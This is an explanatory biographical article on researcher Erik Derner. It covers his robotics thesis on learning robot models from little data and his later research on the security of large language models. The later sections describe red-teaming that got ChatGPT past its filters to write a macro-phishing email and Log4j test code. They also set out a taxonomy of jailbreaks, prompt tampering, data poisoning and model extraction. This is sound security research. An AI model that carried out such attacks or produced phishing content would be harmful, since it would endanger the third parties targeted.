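# Erik Derner: from robot learning to the security of large language models

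## Derner's career and co-authors

Erik Derner is a researcher at the Czech Technical University (CTU) in Prague. He studies the security and biases of large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and their effects on users. He came to the subject from robotics. His doctorate, completed in 2022, was about how a robot can learn a usable model of itself from very little data.

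He is also an Associate Scientist at ELLIS Alicante, a non-profit research foundation in Spain. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a research network with local units in many cities. The Alicante unit studies the relation between people and AI, and ELLIS Alicante (2024) describes itself as the only unit in the network devoted entirely to this subject. The Prague unit is at CTU's Czech Institute of Informatics, Robotics, and Cybernetics (CIIRC), where Derner has done most of his research. According to his ELLIS Alicante staff profile, *Erik Derner*, he co-leads the task on security and safety in the European project ELLIOT. ELLIS Alicante's Spanish-language site still listed him as an Associate Scientist in July 2026.

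ELLIOT aims to build open foundation models, which are large neural networks trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The models are meant to be multimodal, taking in images, video, sensor signals, factory measurements and satellite data as well as text. The project runs from July 2025 to June 2029 with just under €25 million in European Union funding, of which CIIRC CTU receives €937,500. Thirty organisations from 12 countries take part, including both of Derner's institutions, and the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas in Greece coordinates the work. For the Spanish side, *ELLIOT, a Flagship Initiative to Research and Develop Open Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (de Miguel, 2025) lists fairness, transparency and AI safety among the contributions. According to CIIRC CTU's *ELLIOT*, Prague's share of the security work is to make the models resist attacks such as the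 manipulation of training data, and to help develop tools that check them against ethical guidelines and the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

### From Open Informatics to a doctorate in robotics

Derner took his bachelor's and master's degrees at CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering, in the selective Open Informatics programme. On his website, he credits the programme with his grounding in machine learning and mathematics. He spent a semester at the Technical University of Denmark in 2013–2014 and another at a computer vision laboratory in Ljubljana in 2015. During his master's degree, which was in artificial intelligence and computer vision, the CTU researcher Jiří Kubalík introduced him to algorithms that imitate biological evolution. Derner (2022) recalls in the acknowledgments of his doctoral thesis, *Data-Efficient Methods for Model Learning and Control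 in Robotics*, that Kubalík brought him into the research team.

Derner's thesis is dated February 2022, and he defended it that May. His supervisor was Robert Babuška, a specialist in control and robotics with positions in Prague and Delft. The subject of the thesis is easiest to understand in the context of reinforcement learning, the control method used in much of the group's work.

Reinforcement learning means learning to choose actions that maximise cumulative reward. At each step, the program observes the robot's state (such as its position and speed), chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. For example, a robot might lose one point for every second it takes to reach a target. Over many attempts, the program adjusts its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state, to increase the total reward for each run. The total matters because a good action often brings no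 immediate benefit. A robot facing the wrong way has to spend time turning before it can get closer to the target.

Derner, Kubalík and Babuska point out in *Data-driven construction of symbolic process models for reinforcement learning* that the program fails many times before it finds an acceptable policy, and that real robots usually cannot withstand so many failures. A dynamic model, a set of equations that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and control input, reduces this problem because the program can try out actions on the equations instead of on the robot. The thesis is about finding these equations from small data sets and, in its last part, about helping a robot locate itself in changing surroundings.

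Derner wrote his thesis within Robotics for Industry 4.0, a project that Babuška led from June 2017 to June 2023. "Industry 4.0" is a label for factories in which machines exchange data and run with little human intervention. Derner worked mostly on data-efficient learning and the long-term autonomy of mobile robots. In 2017 he spent three months at Delft University of Technology, working in cognitive robotics. He also spent a total of ten months at the Robotics Lab of Carlos III University of Madrid, over two stays in 2018–2019 and 2021. He published six papers with Ramón Barber, Clara Gómez and Alejandra Hernández of that lab on how mobile robots navigate, recognise rooms and search for objects indoors. The thesis chapter on changing surroundings came out of this collaboration.

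The thesis won two awards. The first was the 2023 Dean's Prize for a prestigious dissertation, from CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering. Derner was one of three winners that year, according to CIIRC CTU's *Erik Derner Awarded FEE Dean’s Prize for a Prestigious Dissertation*, although ELLIS Alicante announced it as a prize for the best doctoral thesis. The second was the Werner von Siemens Award 2023 for the best thesis on Industry 4.0, which he received in March 2024. He had been working on chatbots for about a year by then. The Czech branch of Siemens runs this competition with universities and the Academy of Sciences, and juries picked 20 winners from 496 applications across all categories (Czech Technical University in Prague, 2024).

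### The move to language models

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a prompt, the message a user types in. In the main phase of training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Developers then fine-tune the network on a smaller set of examples and on human judgements of its replies, so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. Anyone can use the resulting system, or try to misuse it, by writing in ordinary language.

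Language models are close to the opposite of the models Derner had been building, which were short equations. In his thesis, he objected to deep neural networks because they need a great deal of data and computing power, and because nobody can tell from them how they reach a result. Language models have the same features on a much larger scale.

Derner moved from robot learning to the security of large language models over about a year and a half. In 2022 he spent two months at ELLIS Alicante. That September he and Jan Zahálka, a CIIRC researcher who works on the security of machine learning, presented a poster titled *Benefits and Risks of AI Companions* at the ELLIS Doctoral Symposium in Alicante. An AI companion is a chatbot that serves its user as a conversation partner or friend. The poster is the earliest item on Derner's publication list about how conversational AI affects people,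 and it came two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

His first paper on ChatGPT, *Beyond the Safeguards* (Derner and Batistič, 2023), followed in May 2023. It describes attempts to get around the content filters of the ChatGPT version of 13 February 2023, so the experiments date from that spring. The paper lists CIIRC as Derner's only affiliation and his co-author, Kristina Batistič, as an independent researcher in Ljubljana. Robotics for Industry 4.0 still had a month to run. He became a postdoctoral researcher at Alicante, in the team of the unit's director, Nuria Oliver, on 1 September 2023, according to ELLIS's page on his project, *Erik Derner*.

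So Derner was already doing security research in Prague, where Zahálka was a colleague, before he started the job in Alicante. The aims of the Alicante project support this. ELLIS lists two main ones: evaluating and reducing bias in language corpora and models, and studying how people interact with such models, including effects on privacy, trust and psychological well-being. It mentions security only as one of several qualities that a good model should have. Alicante may still have influenced the security research, since Derner had been there the year before and an affiliation on a paper shows where an author worked, not where the idea came from. Most likely, he brought the security research with him and the bias research grew out of the new post.

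Through that post, he joined VIVES in the same month. VIVES is a Spanish project that builds AI tools for Spanish and the country's co-official languages, and Derner's postdoctoral plan included a case study on Valencian. By January 2024, ELLIS Alicante listed the security, privacy and reliability of generative AI among his goals, and part of his work fell under RESUMAIS, a centre for responsible AI that Intel co-funds.

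Derner moved away from robotics gradually. Under the ELLIS postdoctoral programme he kept working with Babuška's group at CIIRC, with two exchange periods of almost seven weeks each, in the winters of 2023–2024 and 2024–2025. *SymFormer* (Vastl, Kulhánek and colleagues, March 2024), which he co-authored, used a neural network to find formulas that fit data.

Derner does not seem to have said publicly why he changed subject. The closest he came was a remark on receiving the Siemens award, quoted by de Miguel (2024) in *ELLIS Alicante’s Researcher Erik Derner receives Werner von Siemens Award 2023*, that he wanted people to see technological development as "much more of an opportunity for society than a cause for concern". This attitude is slightly surprising, since he had spent the previous year cataloguing ways to abuse technology, and it is too general to explain the move. ChatGPT's sudden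 popularity is an obvious candidate, but Derner and Batistič open their paper with it as a reason for the research, not as an explanation of his change of subject.

The postdoctoral position ran until 31 August 2025. By October, ELLIS Alicante listed him as a CTU researcher with his present role in ELLIOT. He still works with researchers in Spain. With Oliver and Juan Antonio Pérez Ortiz of the University of Alicante, he supervises Diego Miguel Lozano, a doctoral student at ELLIS Alicante who works on the security of multimodal language models. In March 2026 he gave a seminar at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, another ELLIOT partner. The abstract covered topics from gender bias to mental health crises. He described their common theme as the need to match progress in language models with equally rigorous work on evaluation, safety, fairness and responsible deployment.

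### Co-authors

Every publication listed on Derner's website, apart from the thesis, has at least one co-author. The findings are therefore joint work, and the variety of co-authors explains a good deal about the range of subjects.

Babuška and Kubalík were Derner's co-authors in his robotics years. Of the twenty papers on that list about robotics, computer vision and symbolic regression (the search for a formula that fits data), Babuška co-wrote eighteen and Kubalík eleven. Babuška studied control engineering at CTU, received his doctorate in Delft in 1997 and became known for fuzzy modelling, which describes complicated systems through rules with gradual instead of sharp boundaries. He is a full professor at Delft and has also led the Machine Learning group at CIIRC. Kubalík, a CIIRC researcher, works on evolutionary computation, in which a program improves candidate solutions by repeatedly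 mutating and selecting them. He and Derner applied it to robot models from 2017 onwards.

Jonáš Kulhánek joined the group as an undergraduate. Derner lists Kulhánek's 2019 bachelor's thesis, on visual navigation with deep reinforcement learning, among the student projects he supervised. The two later published together on robots that navigate by camera, on generating new views of a scene from a few images, and on symbolic regression. The work on view generation and symbolic regression used transformers, the neural network architecture used in most large language models. Derner therefore had some practical experience with transformers before he began to write about the risks of large language models.

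Batistič is Derner's most regular co-author on security. She trained in cybersecurity at KTH in Stockholm and the Technical University of Denmark, which award a double master's degree in the subject, and has worked in the field since 2016 for clients ranging from small firms to global companies. After the ChatGPT paper, she and Derner worked with Zahálka and Babuška on *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (2023), which classifies attacks that work through prompts and responses alone. They deliberately left out tampering with a model during training. The ELLIOT work at CIIRC is broader because it includes attacks on training data. The journal version of the taxonomy, published in August 2024, lists Derner's affiliations as both Alicante and CIIRC. In 2025 he and Batistič published two more papers, one on red teaming (deliberately trying to make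 a system fail) in several languages and with images, and the other on gender in Czech and Slovenian texts written by language models.

Zahálka received his doctorate in computer science from the University of Amsterdam in 2017 and has also designed an attack that damages image classifiers. He is the only colleague from Prague who worked on both new lines of research, the security work and the studies of users. In one of the user studies, he and Derner worked with Oliver and Dalibor Kučera, a Czech psychologist, to test whether ChatGPT can judge a person's personality from a text. Kučera also worked with Derner on a 2026 study of how a chatbot's communication style affects people.

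Oliver co-founded and directs ELLIS Alicante. She works on human-centric AI, research that starts from the needs and weaknesses of the people who use a system. She has co-written the group's studies of gender bias, users and mental health. Adrián Arnaiz-Rodríguez is the first author of the mental health study, and Derner is the third of eight. Sara Sansalvador de la Fuente, the second author of the gender bias work, began working on the subject as an intern supervised by Derner. In February 2026, Derner and Oliver published a study in *Nature Communications* with Thilo Hagendorff, a German researcher who works on the ethics and safety of AI. The study is about reasoning models that jailbreak other models, that is, get them to produce output their safeguards are meant to prevent.

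## Learning robot models from small data sets

Engineers can derive a model of a robot's motion from physics or learn one from measurements, and Derner's thesis starts from the drawbacks of both. Physical formulas are short and readable, but they leave out effects that are hard to calculate, such as friction or the air flow around a drone. A deep neural network can pick up these effects from data, but it needs many samples because it may have hundreds of thousands of weights to adjust. Derner wanted models that a computer learns from data but that still look like physical formulas. The main chapters of the thesis adapt papers he wrote with Kubalík, Babuška and others.

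The models have the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

where x(k) is the robot's state at time step k, u(k) is the control input and f is the unknown function. For a robot on two wheels, the state consists of two position coordinates and a heading, and the input consists of a forward speed and a turning speed. Each training sample records a state, an input and the state that followed. The method learns a separate formula for each state variable.

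### How symbolic regression finds a formula

In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the formula, such as a straight line, and the computer finds the coefficients. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. In the thesis, every formula is a weighted sum:

f(x, u) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x, u) + β₂f₂(x, u) + …

The expressions f₁, f₂ and so on are called features. One of them might be the forward speed multiplied by the cosine of the heading. The numbers β₀, β₁, β₂ are the coefficients.

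The user first chooses elementary functions, such as addition, subtraction, multiplication, sine and cosine. The user also limits the number of features and how deeply functions can be nested. Without these limits, the search could produce a huge formula that fits the noise in the training data and predicts poorly on new data.

An algorithm called single node genetic programming then builds the features. It stores them in a row of nodes, each holding a constant, a variable or a function. A function node takes its inputs only from nodes to its left. If the row begins with the number 2 and the variable x, a later node can add them to make 2 + x, and another can take the sine of the result. Markers at the end of the row show which expressions currently serve as features.

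The search mutates this row by picking a node and connecting one of its inputs to a different node to its left. It then calculates the coefficients by least squares, which directly finds the values with the smallest total squared error. If the new formula fits the training data at least as well as the old one, the search keeps it. Otherwise, it discards the change and tries another. Most experiments in the thesis used 500 nodes and 30,000 rounds. Because the mutations are random, each run ends with a different formula, so the thesis usually reports the median error of 30 or 50 runs.

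### From a formula to a control action

A dynamic model predicts what an input will do, but the controller still has to choose an input. For this, the thesis uses reinforcement learning. Here ρ is the reward for a single step, and the value V(x) of a state is the total reward the robot can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The values satisfy the Bellman equation:

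V(x) = max over u of [ρ(x, u, f(x, u)) + γV(f(x, u))]

The value of a state is the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The learned formula f predicts the next state, so the computer can calculate the values without moving the robot. It starts from a guess and recalculates until the values settle. Then, at every time step, the controller uses f to predict where each input on a fixed list leads and applies the one with the highest sum in the brackets.

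In one of the thesis's tasks, a wheeled robot gets a reward of −1 for every step outside a small target area and 0 inside it, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A state with two penalised steps remaining has a value of −1 − 0.99 = −1.99, and a state with three has a value of about −2.97. The controller compares 231 combinations of forward and turning speed and picks the one that leads to the best predicted state. This gives the fastest route to the target without anyone having programmed it. If the model f is wrong, the controller compares the wrong states, so a small average prediction error does not guarantee good control.

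### Recovering a known equation

The simplest test used a simulated two-wheeled robot with known equations. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, its first position coordinate x follows

x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.05 v cos(φ)

where v is the forward speed and φ the heading. From 100 noise-free samples, one run with two features found 1.0 as the coefficient of x(k) and 0.0499998879 as the coefficient of v cos(φ). The median error over 30 runs was about 2×10⁻⁹ metres. With only one feature it was about 0.1 metres, some fifty million times larger.

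This is because mutation has to find the expressions, while least squares finds their coefficients. With two features, the search only has to find x and v cos(φ), and least squares supplies the coefficients 1 and 0.05. With one feature, the whole sum has to fit inside a single expression. Least squares can scale that expression but cannot change the proportion between its two parts, so the search has to build 0.05 out of constants and functions by random mutation. Derner and colleagues gave this explanation in their 2018 conference paper. Too many features can also cause problems. With ten features and only ten samples, there are more coefficients than samples, and the method could not reliably find a model. *Constructing parsimonious analytic models for dynamic systems via symbolic regression* (Derner, Kubalík and colleagues, 2020) recommends using at least as many features as the expected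 number of terms, or about ten if that number is unknown. It also reports comparable results from repeating the test with another genetic programming algorithm.

This was an easy problem, since the data had no noise and the list of functions contained everything the true equation needed. A simulated pendulum shows the effect of noise. With 100 noise-free samples, the median error in the predicted angle was 0.018 radians. When the group added noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 radians to the angle, and proportionate noise to the velocity, the error rose about eightfold, to 0.145 radians.

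### The walking robot and the pendulum

LEO is a two-legged robot attached to a boom that stops it from falling sideways. Its 14 state variables are the angles of the torso, hips, knees and ankles, and the corresponding angular velocities. The group recorded data from a simulation of LEO learning to walk. They then compared symbolic regression with two neural networks, using 1,000 training samples and the same test data for all three. One network had four hidden layers of 200 units each, and the other had one hidden layer of 512 units.

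Symbolic regression predicted the angles much more accurately, with an average error of 0.024 radians, compared with 0.12 for the shallower network and 0.18 for the deeper one. The three methods were close on the angular velocities, though the shallower network was slightly better than symbolic regression on all seven. A likely explanation for the difference on angles is that the next angle is roughly the current angle plus velocity times the time step, which a formula can express in two terms but a network has to approximate with thousands of weights. Velocities depend on motors, friction and impacts with the ground, which have no such simple formula.

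The thesis also describes the difference between training on 100 and on 5,000 samples as negligible in most cases, which seems too generous. For the models with ten features, the larger data set reduced the error by 30% to 54%, depending on the variable. The 100-sample models may still be good enough for some purposes, but nobody tested them in a controller for LEO.

The group tested control on a real pendulum, a weight on a motor-driven arm. The task was to swing the weight up and balance it there. The controller could apply at most 2 volts, too little to lift the weight directly from most positions, so it had to swing the arm back and forth first. To collect data, the group applied random voltages for five seconds and recorded 100 samples. They set aside every third sample for testing, which left only about 67 for learning the models. They learned 30 models and chose the one with the lowest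 test error, and the resulting controller swung the pendulum up.

They then recorded eight swing-ups, added this data and learned the model again. The median error for the angular velocity fell from 0.60 to 0.34 radians per second. In 50 runs with each model, the refined one gave clearly higher reward. This is the thesis's best evidence for its main claim, because the data came from a real machine and the model had to work in a controller.

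Derner also compared methods on the simulated pendulum, with 1,000 noise-free samples. The errors for the angle were 0.006 radians for symbolic regression, 0.068 for a neural network and 0.173 for local linear regression, which fits a simple model to the nearest stored samples. Derner concludes in the thesis that symbolic regression was at least ten times better than both alternatives. That is true for the angle, but for the angular velocity the error of symbolic regression was only about five times smaller than the network's.

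### Choosing informative samples

A working robot soon collects more data than symbolic regression can process, and most of it is repetitive. For example, a transport robot drives the same routes all day. *Selecting Informative Data Samples for Model Learning Through Symbolic Regression* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2021) proposes choosing samples by prediction error. The method, PERMIT, learns models from a few samples and uses those models to predict all the stored samples. It then adds the sample with the largest average squared error to the training set and repeats the process.

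An older method looks for the sample on which several models disagree most. It generally works well but misses cases where all the models make the same mistake. PERMIT catches these cases and can also work with a single model.

The group tested both methods on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled research robot, starting from five samples and adding one at a time. The methods performed about equally well, and both far outperformed choosing samples at random or in the order of recording. With a model learned from just 24 samples, the real robot drove to a target position and heading.

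But the figure of 24 is a little misleading. The robot had recorded 500 samples for PERMIT to choose from, and another 250 that the group used to pick the best of 50 models in each round. So the method reduces the data needed for training but not the data the robot has to collect. The saving in computing time also depends on the settings. On one core of a laptop, one run took about 28 seconds with 20 samples and 240 seconds with 500. At 28 seconds each, fitting 50 models takes about 23 minutes per round unless the runs are done in parallel.

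Another potential weakness of choosing by error is that a faulty measurement also produces a large error. According to Derner and colleagues, the method still works if fewer than 10% of the records are faulty.

### Adding physical constraints

A formula can fit the data very well and still make physically impossible predictions. A wheeled robot cannot slide sideways, but a learned model may predict that it can, and a controller would then rely on this impossible movement. The thesis therefore adds a second objective to the search, so that models are judged on how well they obey known physical rules as well as how well they fit the data.

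For the TurtleBot, one rule is that the robot's velocity must be zero when its forward speed is zero. The program turns each rule into 50 artificial samples and measures how badly a formula violates them. It keeps a population of formulas and gives priority to those that no other formula beats on both data error and rule violation. At the end, it selects the formula with the lowest data error among those whose violation is below a threshold.

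Without constraints, the median model for velocity along the first axis had an error of only 0.006 metres per second on the test data, but 40 metres per second on the artificial samples, where the robot should have had no velocity in that direction. With constraints, the error on the artificial samples fell to 0.016 metres per second, and the fit to the data improved slightly. The artificial samples covered positions up to ten metres from the origin, so the large error probably comes from formulas that become inaccurate far from their training data.

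Engineers often already have an approximate formula, and the thesis shows how to include it as a fixed feature. Least squares fits the formula's coefficient, and the search adds features to correct its errors. For one acceleration of a Parrot Bebop 2 drone, this reduced the median error of the constrained models from 1.15 to 0.22 metres per second squared. Splitting the formula into three features reduced the error to 0.20. Without constraints, including the formula made no statistically significant difference on the drone.

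Kubalík, Derner and Babuška extended the approach in *Multi-objective symbolic regression for physics-aware dynamic modeling* (2021). They noticed that the final formulas often all descended from one early formula, so they limited how many could share an ancestor. Because the formulas never exchanged features during this search, they added a second phase to combine features from different formulas. They also automated the choice of the final model, which had mostly required an expert.

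The formulas are much smaller than neural networks, but an engineer could not easily explain every part of them. In the TurtleBot example, the leading term is the textbook formula multiplied by about 0.85, and Derner suggests that the robot may drive more slowly than commanded. He wanted formulas to provide this kind of insight. But the same model has many smaller terms, including the sine of the sine of the robot's position. These terms are probably compensating for quirks in the data, because a robot's position on a flat floor should not affect its speed.

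### Finding a position in a changing room

The last part of the thesis is about a model of the robot's surroundings and does not use symbolic regression. The robot has a camera and a database of earlier images, each stored with the position where the robot took it. To locate itself, the robot compares its current view with these images and uses the position stored with the best match. The comparison uses visual features, small distinctive patches such as the corner of a shelf. If someone moves the furniture, many patches no longer match.

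The solution is to give each patch a weight, initially 0.5, and to let reliable patches count for more. After finding a match, the program compares each stored patch with the same place in the new image. It calculates a similarity s between 0 and 1 and changes the weight w to 2sw, with a maximum of 1. A patch on a wall gains weight over time, while a patch on a toolbox loses weight once someone takes the toolbox away. The program updates the weights only when the match is very likely to be correct, because a wrong match would damage the database.

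In four rooms in Madrid and Prague, the weights reduced the position error by 6% to 27%. On a public data set with more than 10,000 images of eight places in an office, they raised the share of correctly recognised places by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. About a year after the first images, the method recognised 50.6% of places, compared with 46.5% for FAB-MAP, a popular alternative. FAB-MAP was slightly better in the first week. The robot also recorded at night, so many of the images were completely dark, which lowered all the scores.

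The gains are modest but fairly consistent, and the method needs little computation. It never adds new patches, however, so it fails if a place changes almost completely.

### Run time and real-world tests

The run time of symbolic regression grows in proportion to the number of samples and variables, which is better than the exponential growth of some other methods. But for a system the size of LEO, one run takes up to 20 minutes and produces a formula for one variable, so a full model could take almost five hours on a single processor core. A robot therefore cannot revise its model within seconds. In the control scheme of Derner and colleagues, symbolic regression runs in the background while the robot continues to use its existing controller.

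The real-world control tests used a pendulum with two state variables and a wheeled robot with three. LEO was only simulated in these experiments. The drone was real, but the group only checked predictions against recorded flights, and the thesis leaves control with the constrained models for future work. So the thesis shows that a few dozen well-chosen samples can be enough to control a simple machine, but for complicated machines it shows good predictions of only some variables and not yet good control.

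### Neural networks and later symbolic regression

Derner objected to neural networks but used them where formulas were impractical. A camera image contains thousands of pixel values, far too many for a short equation. In end-to-end deep reinforcement learning, a neural network turns images directly into movements and learns from rewards. Kulhánek, Derner and Babuška applied this method to real rooms in *Visual Navigation in Real-World Indoor Environments Using End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which appeared in a journal in 2021. An earlier conference paper on the subject had 36 citations by the time of the thesis, more than any other paper on Derner's list.

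SymFormer applies a transformer, a type of neural network, to symbolic regression. After training once on a huge number of formulas, it can propose a formula for new data in seconds, whereas genetic programming starts from scratch with every new data set. Vastl and colleagues released the first version in May 2022, almost two years before the journal version.

Many earlier transformers produced only the skeleton of a formula, and the numbers had to be calculated separately. SymFormer produces both together. It writes each number as a decimal fraction and a power of ten, so 1781.5 becomes 0.17815 and 10⁴. It generates hundreds of candidate formulas, fine-tunes their numbers and keeps the formula with the lowest error. *End-to-end symbolic regression with transformers* (Kamienny, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2022) had presented a similar idea a month before the first version of SymFormer was published.

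Training SymFormer took about 33 hours on eight high-end graphics processors and used 130 million formulas with one variable and 100 million with two. In Vastl and colleagues' benchmarks, it was competitive in accuracy with two other neural methods and faster than both. But it only handles formulas with one or two input variables. The TurtleBot model has five and LEO's has twenty, so SymFormer could not replace genetic programming in Derner's robotics work.

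Since then, researchers have increasingly turned to large language models for symbolic regression. *Finetuning Large Language Model as an Effective Symbolic Regressor* (2025) adapts one to the task, and *EvoMO-SR* (2026) combines language models with the evolution of formulas. Genetic programming is still in use. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026), language models write the rules for choosing which formulas produce the next generation. One new problem is that a language model may reproduce a famous equation from its training text instead of finding it from the data. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) therefore uses a benchmark of 239 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, which rewrites known equations in unfamiliar forms or combines them with invented terms.

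## Classifying the security risks of language models

In their May 2023 paper on ChatGPT, Derner and Batistič collected security risks that include leaks of private information. A language model can repeat someone's phone number from its training text, just as it can repeat an equation and spoil a test of symbolic regression. In Derner's papers, security has its usual meaning in computing, which is protecting a system and its users from people who want to cause harm. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer by accident is unreliable, but a wrong answer is a security problem only if somebody causes or exploits it.

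### The 2023 paper on ChatGPT

Derner and Batistič divided the risks into six areas: information gathering, malicious text, malicious code, disclosure of personal information, fraudulent services and unethical content. In most of them, someone uses ChatGPT against somebody else. For example, a criminal might use it to research a company or to write a phishing email, which imitates a trustworthy sender to obtain passwords or install malware. The victims of fraudulent services are people who want to use ChatGPT themselves. Criminals build fake ChatGPT apps that steal card numbers or account details from anyone who installs them.

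Derner and Batistič typed prompts into ChatGPT's web interface to see what its content filters let through. ChatGPT listed the IT systems that a certain bank supposedly used. It wrote an email that told employees about a pay rise and asked them to enable macros, small programs inside Office documents, in an attached Excel file. An attacker could send this email with an infected file. ChatGPT also made up rumours about a politician's private life. It first refused to write test code for the Log4j vulnerability, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library, and insulting remarks about an ethnic group, but it later produced both. For fraudulent services, Derner and Batistič relied on published reports.

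The paper gives examples without success rates. They show that ChatGPT could produce such output, but not how often it did so or whether another model would have been safer. Derner and Batistič also did not measure how much the output would help an attacker. The list of bank systems includes two products with almost the same description, so part of it may be guesswork, and they warn that such answers need checking. The Log4j code only tests whether a system has the flaw, which is also a normal task for a security team. Reassuringly, when ChatGPT ignored its safeguards, it still did not disclose private data about ordinary people, only public information and some details it had apparently made up.

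Derner and Batistič recommend protecting against misuse through constant monitoring, user feedback and open collaboration with researchers. They also suggest blocking certain keywords, borrowing methods from defences against code injection, searching the output for suspicious patterns and using AI to filter the replies. They did not test any of these measures. The pay-rise email would be difficult to filter because, apart from the request to enable macros, it reads like any message from a personnel department. A filter strict enough to stop it would probably stop many legitimate emails too. Derner and Batistič see the main challenge as preventing misuse while keeping the model useful.

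They also point out that they studied only one version of one chatbot, and that manual experiments may not capture the complexity of real attacks. OpenAI released GPT-4 a month after the version they tested, and a few preliminary experiments suggested that the findings still applied. For the journal version of their taxonomy, Derner and his co-authors repeated four of the examples on a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, with similar results. The answer about a bank's IT systems was now much more specific and even gave the number of servers the bank was moving to the cloud. Four more examples are too few to estimate a success rate, but they make it less likely that the problems were limited to one early version. All the models tested are now long out of date.

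### The taxonomy's scope and categories

The six areas help raise awareness, but they mix different kinds of things. Malicious code is something an attacker makes, while a fraudulent service is a way to reach victims. Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2023) proposed a more systematic classification in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Large Language Models*. The journal version adds one more attack, data poisoning.

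The taxonomy covers only prompt-based attacks, which work through prompts and responses. The attacker has no inside access to the model and knows little or nothing about how it works. Derner and colleagues leave out conventional attacks on the computers that host the model, direct changes to its weights, and training backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training to make the model misbehave on a particular input. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) covers backdoors but not attempts to steal a model, which Derner and colleagues include.

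The taxonomy has two axes. One is the target, which can be the user, the model or a third party. An attack on a third party uses the model to harm someone outside the conversation. The other is the CIA triad, the three properties that information security protects. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see the information. Integrity means it stays accurate and complete, and availability means authorised people can use it when they need it.

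| Target | Attack | Property | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Eavesdropping | Confidentiality | Reads prompts and responses in transit |
| User | Prompt tampering | Integrity | Changes a prompt before it reaches the model |
| User | Response tampering | Integrity | Changes a response before it reaches the user |
| User | Prompt blocking | Availability | Intercepts and discards a prompt |
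| User | Response blocking | Availability | Stops a response from reaching the user |
| User | Prompt bloating | Availability | Alters a prompt so that the response is too long to be useful |
| Model | Model extraction | Confidentiality | Tries to copy the model's structure and weights |
| Model | Membership inference | Confidentiality | Tries to find out whether the training data contained a particular item |
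| Model | Information gathering, as a type of membership inference | Confidentiality | Gets the model to reveal protected or sensitive information |
| Model | Model manipulation | Integrity | Makes the model do something its developers did not intend |
| Model | Data poisoning | Integrity | Plants false information or feedback in conversations that later serve as training data |
| Model | Intensive prompts | Availability | Slows the model down with prompts that take a lot of computing |
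| Third party | Malicious text generation | Any | Produces disinformation, offensive content, phishing emails or spam |
| Third party | Malicious code generation | Any | Produces malware or other code for attacks |
| Third party | Detection evasion | Any | Produces text that gets past filters and security systems |

Data poisoning is listed under integrity here because Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe it as compromising the integrity of the model. Derner and colleagues do not name the property it affects. The form of data poisoning in the taxonomy works only if the developer trains on users' conversations. Small services are easier targets because an attacker needs fewer false conversations to influence the model.

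Jailbreaks are a form of model manipulation and often the first step in an attack on a third party, so they do not have their own row in the table. Red teaming uses similar techniques to find weaknesses that developers can then fix. The ChatGPT experiments of 2023 were small-scale red teaming.

One of the group's examples is a doctor who uses a chatbot for help with a diagnosis. Suppose the model answers correctly, but an attacker changes the answer before it reaches the doctor. The target is the user, because the attack happens after the model has produced its answer. The attack violates integrity, because it alters the answer. Deleting the answer would be an attack on availability, and only reading it would be an attack on confidentiality. The classification also helps with choosing a defence. In this case, the hospital needs to secure the connection and make sure that its staff use the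 genuine service, since a better model would not prevent the attack.

The group's experiments with attacks on users were much simpler than this. To demonstrate prompt tampering, they put an instruction to answer wrongly before a question about the capital of Spain, and ChatGPT answered Lisbon. For prompt bloating, they made it hide the name of the author of *1984* in a long text about dystopian literature. Because they typed the altered prompts themselves, the experiments show what a tampered prompt can do, but not how easily an attacker could intercept one.

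### Chained attacks and access control

Attackers can combine the attacks in the table with each other and with conventional attacks, in a sequence that security specialists call a kill chain. In an example by Derner and colleagues, an attacker manipulates a model into revealing sensitive information about key people in a company, has it write a phishing email to one of them, and finally gains access to the company's systems. The company's security team might see only the email and the break-in, while the chatbot's provider might see only two odd requests. This is a good reason to design a taxonomy of language model attacks that fits together with existing taxonomies, as the group set out to do.

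They did not try out the chain, but other researchers have since tested part of it. *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*, by Günnemann, Laskov and colleagues, reports on an expert seminar in November 2025. Giovanni Apruzzese presented results there on phishing emails that language models wrote using simple research in public sources. The emails targeted 18,000 employees of three organisations, so the results are far better evidence than a single email in an appendix.

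The group also argues that access control, which lets only authorised people use a system, is important but not sufficient. It helps against attacks on users, because an outsider first has to get into the connection between the user and the model. But someone who attacks the model can be a registered customer who has logged in correctly. The attack is in the text of the prompt, which software cannot check as simply as a password. Derner and colleagues say that judging prompts essentially requires an AI. Attacks on third parties are an even harder problem because the harm happens outside the system, often to people who have never used it.

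Two other talks at the 2025 seminar support this argument. Kathrin Grosse of IBM reported that about a third of end users admitted to jailbreaking their chatbots, out of playfulness and curiosity rather than malice. Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania presented evidence that a dedicated attacker can make harmful queries indistinguishable from harmless ones. If he is right, using an AI to check the prompts will not be enough either. Logins still help, because a provider that knows who sent a prompt can at least limit or close the account.

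### Overlaps and gaps

Derner and colleagues wanted their taxonomy to be comprehensive, intuitive and mutually exclusive, meaning that no attack belongs in two categories. The taxonomy is intuitive, but several attacks fit in more than one category.

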